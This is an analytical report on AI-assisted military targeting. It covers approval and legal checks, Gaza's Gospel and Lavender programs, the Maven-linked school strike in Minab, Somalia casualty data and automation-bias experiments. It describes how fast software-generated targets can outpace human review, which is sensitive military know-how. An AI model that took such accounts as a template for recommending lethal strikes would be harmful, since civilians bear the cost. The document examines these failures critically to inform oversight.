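A strike's advantage may depend on a much larger plan. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that must destroy every bridge over a river to stop an enemy advance. Destroying one bridge achieves little, so the crew attacking it cannot judge the advantage from that bridge alone. But if the crew sees fleeing civilians sheltering underneath, it can't assume that the planners allowed for them. It must at least suspend the attack while the civilians leave or it asks for confirmation.

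A good estimate still improves the judgment. If it forecasts six deaths at noon and one at night, the commander has a strong reason to wait, and would need a good explanation for attacking at noon. Estimates probably help most with choices like this, because the military advantage of each option is often similar and the difference in harm is easy to see. Investigators can also compare the estimate with the result.

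Commanders have also used a number to decide who may approve a strike. The 2015 instruction describes a "casualty cutoff value", set for each operation. A strike with a casualty forecast above that value counted as sensitive and required higher-level review. American doctrine dropped the number in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that setting such a number requires a discussion of acceptable harm before an operation. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process was already rigorous. Holewinski's point is a good one, but staff can also start to treat any forecast below the number as permission to strike, which the law does not allow.

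### Weapon, legal advice and clearance

Planners have to consider the time and direction of an attack as well as the weapon. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that fell short or long would land in the river instead of on houses. In 2003, American forces tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when fewer people were in the streets.

Quéguiner argues that a state need not buy precision weapons, but is legally required to use those it has when practically possible. He acknowledges that most legal writers left the choice to the attacker. Griffiths takes a middle position, in which a commander weighs the benefit to civilians of using a precision weapon now against the disadvantage of not having it later. He also warns that guided bombs can go astray in cities, where radio interference may disrupt their navigation.

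The planner who recommends a weapon and the commander who accepts it are both accountable for the choice. Software can compare the likely damage from each weapon, but only if its designers or users include civilian harm among the criteria. The five criteria in the Maven demonstration did not include civilian harm.

Under American doctrine, a legal adviser must be immediately available, and staff should consult one at every level of command. Software can put the rules of engagement, the map and the estimate on one screen, but the adviser still has to judge how the law applies to those facts and whether they are solid enough to support any advice. To do that, the adviser needs to see the evidence behind a label such as "rocket truck", because the label may be wrong, in which case the advice may not apply to the actual vehicle.

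Clearance means confirming that no friendly aircraft will cross the weapon's path and that no friendly troops, allies or partner agencies are too close. Software is well suited to this because the check mostly involves comparing known positions and times. The software will miss a patrol whose tracker has failed, so a controller should confirm the result with nearby units. Clearance mainly protects friendly forces and does not cover civilians, such as a family living behind the warehouse.

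### Who approves the strike, and who must stop it?

The rules of engagement and the commander's orders determine who may approve a strike. Some sensitive targets need approval from the defence secretary or the president. The approving commander is responsible for the final weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, and has to know which doubts remain as well as which checks are complete.

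Requiring more approvals can greatly delay a strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 2015, planners fighting Islamic State in Syria told Deptula that a target could take over 45 days to approve, because commanders could not attack some targets unless they were completely certain that no collateral damage would occur. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, Beckett (2020) interviewed five officers who knew how targeting worked in that campaign. One said that targets passed through at least seven organisations, and another said that different bodies repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the damage estimate. One strike cell eventually devised its own procedure, outside joint doctrine, which could produce a strike in three hours.

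Beckett calls the repeated vetting redundant and suggests that automatic target recognition might speed it up or even abolish it. The five interviews show that officers found the process slow, but not which reviews prevented mistakes. It would be safer to remove only the reviews that reuse the same evidence. RUSI recommends that European forces delegate more authority so they can act quickly, while keeping robust legal safeguards.

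After approval, anyone carrying out the attack may still have to stop it. Staff must also update their information if time has passed since the planning. Quéguiner describes a crew that has orders to bomb a supposed command centre and then sees a protective emblem, such as a red cross. The crew must suspend the attack, report the emblem and ask for confirmation. The attack stays suspended unless new information shows that the target is military.

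On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that a convoy they had attacked several times was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. After receiving a report of both military and civilian vehicles, they cancelled all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of that decision, but notes that the planners should have had those doubts before the first attack. In the same campaign, a pilot who had already released a weapon at a radar site noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into woods.

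Software can help by alerting the crew when a new vehicle arrives or when someone corrects the no-strike list. It should also make stopping easy. If a crew can continue with one click but must complete a form to suspend the strike, the design discourages suspension, which the law may require.

### Where the checks can fall behind

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out how U.S. Central Command plans strikes, following a description by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

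1. A commander asks for targeting options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with no-strike lists.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available weapons.
4. A lawyer informs the commander about the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff use the plan to write air tasking orders.

Maven most clearly shortens the second and third stages, since it generates targets and matches weapons to them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, said AI can help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Legal review does not automatically get faster too. If software raises the number of proposals from 100 a day to 1,000 and the legal team stays the same size, each proposal gets a tenth of the attention, or most have to wait.

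None of the six stages is devoted to rechecking old database entries. Defense One argues that planners produced targets faster than people could validate them, and links this to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, whose building had once been part of a military base. Speed may well have contributed, but an outdated entry can also mislead planners who work slowly. In their 2018 guidance, the Joint Chiefs encourage automation but tell staff to "avoid the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

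Recording each check would make it easier to see which ones people skipped. The table lists the duties described above and the evidence a reviewer could reasonably ask to see.

| Stage | Person who answers for it | Duty | Evidence that the person did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Imagery analyst | Establish what the object is | Sources, times, and any evidence against the label |
| Military purpose | Operations officer | Show why attacking it would help now | A stated advantage, with the date of the last review |
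| No-strike check | No-strike coordinator | Keep the list accurate and current | The version searched and the age of nearby entries |
| Damage estimate | Collateral damage analyst | Forecast harm and explain the uncertainty | Date of the imagery, assumptions and range of outcomes |
| Choice of means | Weapons planner | Find a feasible way to reduce harm | Alternatives considered and reasons for rejecting them |
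| Legal advice | Legal adviser | Apply the law to the facts | The advice, and the material the adviser saw |
| Clearance | Controller | Keep friendly forces out of danger | Confirmation from nearby units, with the time |
| Approval | Commander with approval authority | Weigh harm against advantage and decide | Reasons, remaining doubts, and the limits of the approval |
| Release | Pilot and crew | Confirm that the facts still hold, or stop | Recorded final check and any call to suspend |
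| Assessment | Assessment team | Find out what the strike did | Imagery, witness reports and a comparison with the forecast |

A time stamp alone is weak evidence, because it shows that someone clicked but not what they examined. But too much paperwork would take time away from the checks. Software could record most of the times, versions and images automatically, so that people would only have to write down their reasons and doubts.

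### After the strike

Under American doctrine, staff preparing a strike also request the surveillance needed to assess the damage afterward. Without that request, the aircraft may leave for its next task before the smoke has cleared enough for the damage to be visible.

The first assessment confirms where the weapon hit and estimates the physical damage. Staff generally do not recommend another attack on that evidence alone, although a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss. A second strike is a new decision because the situation on the ground has changed. Neighbours may have run to the truck to help the wounded, and the original damage estimate did not include them.

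The assessment team also has to decide whether the target was the right one and whether the strike harmed civilians. Software can compare images from before and after the strike and mark a collapsed wall, but it may have no record of who was inside the building. Investigators may need to speak to witnesses, hospitals and aid workers, which takes far longer than marking a target "destroyed".

If the truck was carrying flour, someone must correct the database and look for other targets that came from the same source. Commanders may need to suspend strikes on those targets immediately. The people who produce damage estimates should also be told the result. A headquarters that forecasts no civilian deaths in 100 strikes and investigates none of them will record 100 accurate forecasts, even if civilians died.

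## What happened when these systems were used in war?

Armed forces hold most of the records that would show how carefully people checked targets in wartime, and they have published very few. Outsiders have relied on official statements, interviews with unnamed officers, and counts of the dead. Three campaigns have produced enough of this material to examine: Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, and American strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there in 2017.

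### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Reporting on Gaza centres on two programs. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack, and the Israeli military has publicly acknowledged it. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to be militants, but the military denies using any such system.

The speed of target production is the best-documented aspect of these systems' use in war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its AI-based targeting division had produced 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 war, whereas staff had once found about 50 a year in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, quotes him and compares official totals of targets attacked in successive wars. Israeli forces attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war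 that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with at most 6,231 in 51 days in 2014, or about 122 a day.

Besides the software, another reason for the increase was that commanders attacked many more of what Israeli officers call "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. These made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days. Anonymous intelligence sources told the magazine that the military hit them mainly to put pressure on civilians. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

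The evidence on how people reviewed the Gospel's proposals comes from anonymous sources. A former intelligence officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Someone who had worked in the targeting division said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

Six intelligence officers who had served in the war described the second program in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, describes a similar machine and lists clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

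The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers act on Lavender's selections without examining the underlying intelligence. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of this in a statement that it gave to the Guardian and has also published.

| Question | The officers' account | The military's reply |
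|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that rates people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of approved targets |
| What did people check? | For junior militants, only that the target was a man | Analysts must independently verify every target |
| How many civilian deaths were acceptable? | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks | Staff assess each strike individually, without fixed categories |
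| Which bombs did they use? | Unguided ones, by preference, for junior militants | Precision-guided ones in the clear majority of strikes |

The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds comes from one senior officer, whom the magazine calls B. He said he spent about that long on each target and reviewed dozens a day. Staff still had to examine the expected collateral damage before a strike. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 26 reviewers.

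B.'s check could catch a mistake only when the person marked was a woman. The officers believed the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had picked the wrong person. If 10 of every 100 people marked were marked wrongly, and three of those 10 were women, the check would remove the three women and leave seven wrongly marked men among the remaining 97 people. A man who had been given a militant's old phone would pass the check however long the officer listened. The officers said Lavender also confused militants with their relatives, with police and civil defence workers, and with people who shared a militant's name.

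The 90% result also applied only to the settings that staff had tested. B. said that when targets ran short, officers lowered the score needed for an attack because superiors were shouting at them to bring more. A lower threshold adds less certain matches, so the error rate among the added names was probably above 10%, though one early sample can't show how far above.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a marked person entered a location, often the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but warned that phone location data is too imprecise to place someone in a particular building. The officers said bombs sometimes hit a home after the target had left, because nobody had checked again.

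Human Rights Watch also found data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It resembled press descriptions of a system for monitoring evacuation and planning attacks, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm its use. If staff relied on those figures, they could have badly underestimated how many people were sheltering in a block after more than a million had been ordered to move.

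The military's and the officers' accounts of the human check contradict each other less than they seem to, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts "at least partially consonant" and argues that a list of 37,000 names could be a useful starting point if enough analysts investigated each name. The military and the officers disagree mainly about whether this happened.

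The military's statement that it does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The officer also said that people make the final decisions. But Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used its tools in the current war, or how far it relied on them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Records of decision times and sources, which Manson says are needed to judge American vetting, would help outsiders judge these claims too.

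### Iran: one target every 86 seconds

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. Like the 96-hour average given earlier, this figure measures output, not review time. Several targets can be under review at once, so each review could have taken longer than 86 seconds.

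If every target had been reviewed that day, the average time available would depend on how many teams shared the work:

time per target = number of teams × 24 hours ÷ number of targets

One team reviewing 1,000 targets would have 86 seconds for each. Ten teams splitting the targets would have about 14 minutes for each, and 200 teams would have almost five hours. The Pentagon has not said how many teams there were.

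Staff had also prepared many of the targets long before the war, in the database that Central Command's planners draw on. The slower pace after the first day is consistent with headquarters having saved up targets for the opening day. Stanley's sworn declaration gives 2,000 targets in 96 hours, so if that figure and the first-day figure count the same thing, the next three days averaged about one target every four minutes.

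Preparing a target file early doesn't guarantee a careful review either. Staff may have studied the file closely ten years ago and never opened it again. American forces apparently relied on such a file when they struck a school on the first day of the war.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said at least 165 civilians had died, most of them children, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). By May they put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A June news story, quoted on the Drudge Retort website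 in LampLighter's *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (2026), gave an estimate of 120 deaths that covers only children.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump denied that American forces had carried out the strike, but two American officials told reporters for The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary military investigation had found that they had. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, Central Command officers generated the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school as part of the military base next door. That listing had been wrong for about a decade or more, because a fence had separated the building from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense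 One.

Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Even if the base was active, as it may well have been, a school does not become a lawful target by being beside or inside a base. The base's presence would have made it more important to estimate civilian harm carefully.

An American analyst may have realised in 2019 that a supposed naval facility was an elementary school, but reportedly recorded this in a program that had no link to the official target database. Bloomberg reported the discovery in June 2026, citing people familiar with the investigation. The details here are second-hand. They come from a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reposted on an internet forum by E. Pluribus Unum (2026) in *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. RT has reasons to embarrass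 Washington, but the sentence that LampLighter quotes from the Bloomberg story also mentions an analyst's missed remarks and unconnected intelligence systems.

Newsweek says press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The commanders planning the strikes apparently never received the 2019 note, so "ignored" may be the wrong word for it. If the warning was in a database they did not use, telling them to take warnings more seriously would not have helped.

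#### What the companies say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Both statements could be true. Maven draws on the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, so it could have processed a wrong entry as designed and still have proposed a school. Judging the software fairly would require knowing whether it displayed the entry's age and could have compared the entry with newer images.

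Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). Defense One argues that Claude was an optional addition to Maven that helped people use its other parts and did not recommend targets directly. That makes it less likely that Claude chose the school, but does not rule out a smaller part, such as summarising the target's file.

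#### Whether the Pentagon has published its findings

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. Bloomberg's sources said investigators had finished in April, but Cooper said in May that the inquiry was still approaching its conclusion. The investigators may have finished before senior officials completed their review. In July, the Associated Press (2026) quoted an unnamed American official as saying the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The same month, CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

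#### Where someone could have caught the error

Intelligence staff could first have caught the error in the databases, long before the war. They had years to notice the fence, and schools belong on the no-strike list. If the report about the 2019 analyst is right, the analyst had already done the difficult part by recognising the school, and staff only had to correct the official database and add the school to the no-strike list.

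The best opportunity to check the target during planning was probably when Central Command's officers turned the database entry into coordinates. The building could not move, so they could have looked at recent images of it before the war began. A check would have helped only if they had looked at the building itself, because rereading the entry would have added no evidence, as with the warehouse's old entry in the earlier example.

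The 90-day limit on imagery should have given the collateral damage analyst another chance to catch the error. But an analyst who already believes a building is military will look for civilians around it rather than inside it. The legal adviser and the commander could have asked when the building's use was last confirmed. Unless they asked, they could have spent hours on the decision and still believed they were approving an attack on a naval base.

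Civilians had much less protection at the launch stage. NPR reported that video of the attack showed signs of Tomahawk cruise missiles. Crews fire these missiles from far away and normally have no live view of the target, so nobody was likely to see children in the yard and call off the attack.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument is persuasive on the reported facts, since staff had time to check a fixed building and other American records apparently had the correct information. The United Nations mission went further and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. The unpublished investigation should show what the officers checked.

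### Somalia: civilian deaths before and after Maven

Minab was a single strike, but an analysis by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept covers four years of strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before that date with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

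| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came with the increase in strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than the earlier strikes did. The actual increase was 54, and the other 19 deaths reflect a higher death toll per strike.

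The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could also be due to chance. The first period had only 64 strikes, and a difference of that size would appear roughly one time in four or five even if the true rate had not changed.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. The most important, as The Intercept acknowledges, came earlier in 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules alone could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths from each one. Maven could also have contributed to the number of strikes by finding more targets, but the totals would look much the same in either case.

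The records also do not show which strikes used Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. Some of the 153 strikes probably did not involve the software, since special operations troops there disconnected it at first.

The records also have limits. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the main collector changed partway through the second period. The same page estimates that declared or likely American actions killed 91 to 167 civilians over the whole campaign since 2007. The minimum for just the four years in the comparison is 104, so the comparison must include cases that the estimate of 91 leaves out. A commentary in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, values the Airwars data but warns that careless use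 could mislead readers about whether strikes are increasing.

The analysis supports a narrower conclusion, which Shabibi also draws, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. This matters because supporters had promised greater accuracy. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same area and under the same rules. The Pentagon could do this with its own records, which would also cover cases such as the Barisha strike, where Maven's role became public only years later.

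### What the defenders say

Commanders and other defenders of these systems say that a person made every final decision. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. An earlier RUSI commentary states that Israeli military lawyers must approve every target in Gaza, even if there are hundreds in a day.

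This defence is probably accurate, since even the officers who criticised Lavender said that people authorised the bombings. But a person can approve a target after 20 seconds, or after reading a database entry that is ten years out of date. The RUSI commentary concludes that Israeli personnel approved every strike knowing how many casualties to expect. If so, their approval makes them responsible for the deaths but does not show that they tried hard to prevent those deaths.

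Another argument is that faster analysis leaves people more time for judgment. Cukor's 97-to-3 split between gathering data and analysing it shows why this is plausible. If a team has 100 hours, and each target takes 9.7 hours of gathering and 0.3 hours of judgment, it can handle ten targets. If software cuts the gathering to 0.2 hours, the team could spend 9.8 hours judging each of the ten targets, or it could handle 200 targets and still spend only 0.3 hours judging each. The commander decides which to ask for.

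According to the officers, commanders in Gaza asked for more targets. B. said that checking only the target's sex "saved a lot of time", but described constant pressure to use that time to find more people to attack. RUSI's later article also describes Israel's use of AI as more about speed than accuracy. The evidence for Iran is thinner, but Defense One presents the benefit of quicker planning as moving faster than the enemy can react. That advantage would disappear if staff spent the saved hours on further checks.

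OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the Israeli military also says the Gospel has reduced civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked how that could be true given the scale of the destruction. Her doubt is reasonable, but the destruction doesn't prove that the software was inaccurate. If Lavender had identified 100 junior militants without error, a limit of 15 civilian deaths for each would still have permitted up to 1,500. A 10% error rate would have meant ten wrongly chosen targets. The limit that commanders reportedly set could therefore have led to far more deaths than the program's mistakes.

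B. said that everyone around him had lost someone on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Grief and anger can distort decisions about whom to kill, and a program has neither. But he also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This suggests that the software also removed some of the reluctance that might have led an officer to check again.

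The most promising defence of these systems is that similar software could catch mistakes like the one at Minab. By September 2026, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The automatic comparison with public maps mentioned earlier might have flagged the school. Software could also look for corrections that analysts had made, but it would have found the 2019 note only if someone had connected the software to the system where the analyst wrote the note.

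## Do people catch the software's errors, and what helps them?

American commanders promise that, as Admiral Cooper put it in March 2026, "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Human approval protects people near a target only if whoever makes the final decision can tell when the software is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. An analyst who sees flour sacks on the truck but accepts the software's label of "rocket carrier" makes an error of commission. An analyst who misses a real launcher because the software drew no box around it makes an error of omission. People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than they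 are. For example, an analyst who has seen ten false alarms in a morning may dismiss the eleventh alarm even though it is real.

Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission, which are the easiest to set up. Researchers give people bad advice and count how many follow it.

### Experiments with untrained people

In the early 2000s the U.S. Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect to a new target in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment on how much the software should help operators choose a missile. Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 undergraduates for about an hour and a half and gave them a paper chart of missiles and targets. Each student solved one problem with the chart alone and another with symbols added to the chart that ranked three possible missiles. For half of the students,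 a piece of intelligence that the software could not take into account made its top choice wrong.

The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but not significantly more accurately. They made significantly more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024), though the students given the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder. The designers still took the result as a warning, and the software in their next prototype no longer ranked the missiles. It worked out which ones could reach the target, a laborious search when 128 might be in the air.

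In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger test, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

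People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The advice was random and should have contradicted them only about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where it did. The researchers estimate that people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. If the same is true of soldiers, the tens of thousands of people who began using Maven in 2026 may be entering the riskiest stage.

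But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source. The curve measures how willing people were to follow advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people responded to advice from a robot. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol, and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes,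 and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants who stood by their answer had been more confident in it than those who switched, and people switched less often when their first answer was right, so they were not simply obeying the robot. The online participants also rated the robot, on average, as better at the task than themselves. Switching would have made sense if the robot had been better, but they were wrong to believe this without evidence, since nobody had told them how often it was right.

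When the robot agreed with people, they kept their answer about 98% of the time and also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. If soldiers react the same way, the confidence an analyst reports to a commander may partly depend on whether the software agreed.

### Do military users do better?

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that the public could stand in for soldiers, because there was no reason to think the two groups would differ in identifying aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

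In the easier rounds, the cadets followed an AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public, after the researchers adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, and the cadets slightly disagreed.

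Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't establish this. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task during practice, scoring 77% compared with the public's 52%. Statistical adjustment can reduce the effect of such differences but may not remove it.

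The same study reports that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so a 45% rate would mean the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often soldiers refuse good advice.

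*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether familiarity changes how people respond to advice. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then had to decide how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a fictional wartime scenario. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

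The robot was about as persuasive as the human, with 49% of cadets changing their first answer after its advice and 48% after the human's. There was no correct answer, so the study does not measure errors. It also had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. But the result is a reason for caution about software that both describes a target and recommends a strike, because its advice may affect how people weigh lives as well as what they think they see.

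Wrong advice from software can mislead even trained professionals. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice improved the pilots' performance, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those given none.

More accurate software may also make people check less. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point study cites, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A better program can still lead to fewer mistakes, even if the human check becomes much weaker. Suppose a program raises 100 false alerts and staff approve 15% of them, so 15 get through. If a better program raises only 20, but staff have grown careless and approve 40% of them, eight get through.

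Percentages from laboratory experiments could overstate or understate the problem in a real headquarters. Participants know that nobody will die, so they may not try hard to catch a mistake. Real crews have more training and more sources of information, but they also work long shifts, fear attack and answer to commanders who want targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The experiments are good evidence that people follow wrong advice, but they don't reliably predict how often a particular targeting team will do so.

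### Patriot and Aegis

Some evidence about trained crews comes from two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can label them as friendly or hostile, and have a mode in which they fire without waiting for a person. But the two services taught their crews to use these abilities differently, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

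Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, which made sense because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgment, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it.

In Iraq in 2003, however, most of what Patriot crews saw was friendly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop. If the system had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, crews would have faced 41 false alarms and nine real attacks.

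In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries fired 11 times, according to Breaking Defense. Two of the launches shot down allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of the war's friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and that person confirmed the system's wrong label. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

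After the Tornado shootdown, the Army added safeguards meant to put people firmly in control, but a battery still shot down the F-18. A new rule that requires a crew to decide can't quickly give them the skill to recognise a wrong label.

The Navy gave people more of the work of identifying aircraft. Several sailors take part in this with Aegis, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, but it also told them to assume an aircraft was hostile if time was short and the aircraft did not give the correct response. Doubting the equipment therefore did not always make a crew more cautious about firing.

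In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft. But the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft. If they had relied more on the system, they might not have fired.

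The Army's doctrine probably contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, but there is weaker evidence that the Navy's doctrine contributed to the Vincennes attack. The training manual came out three years after the attack, so it does not show what that crew had learned. Extreme stress might also have led a crew with different training to make the same mistake.

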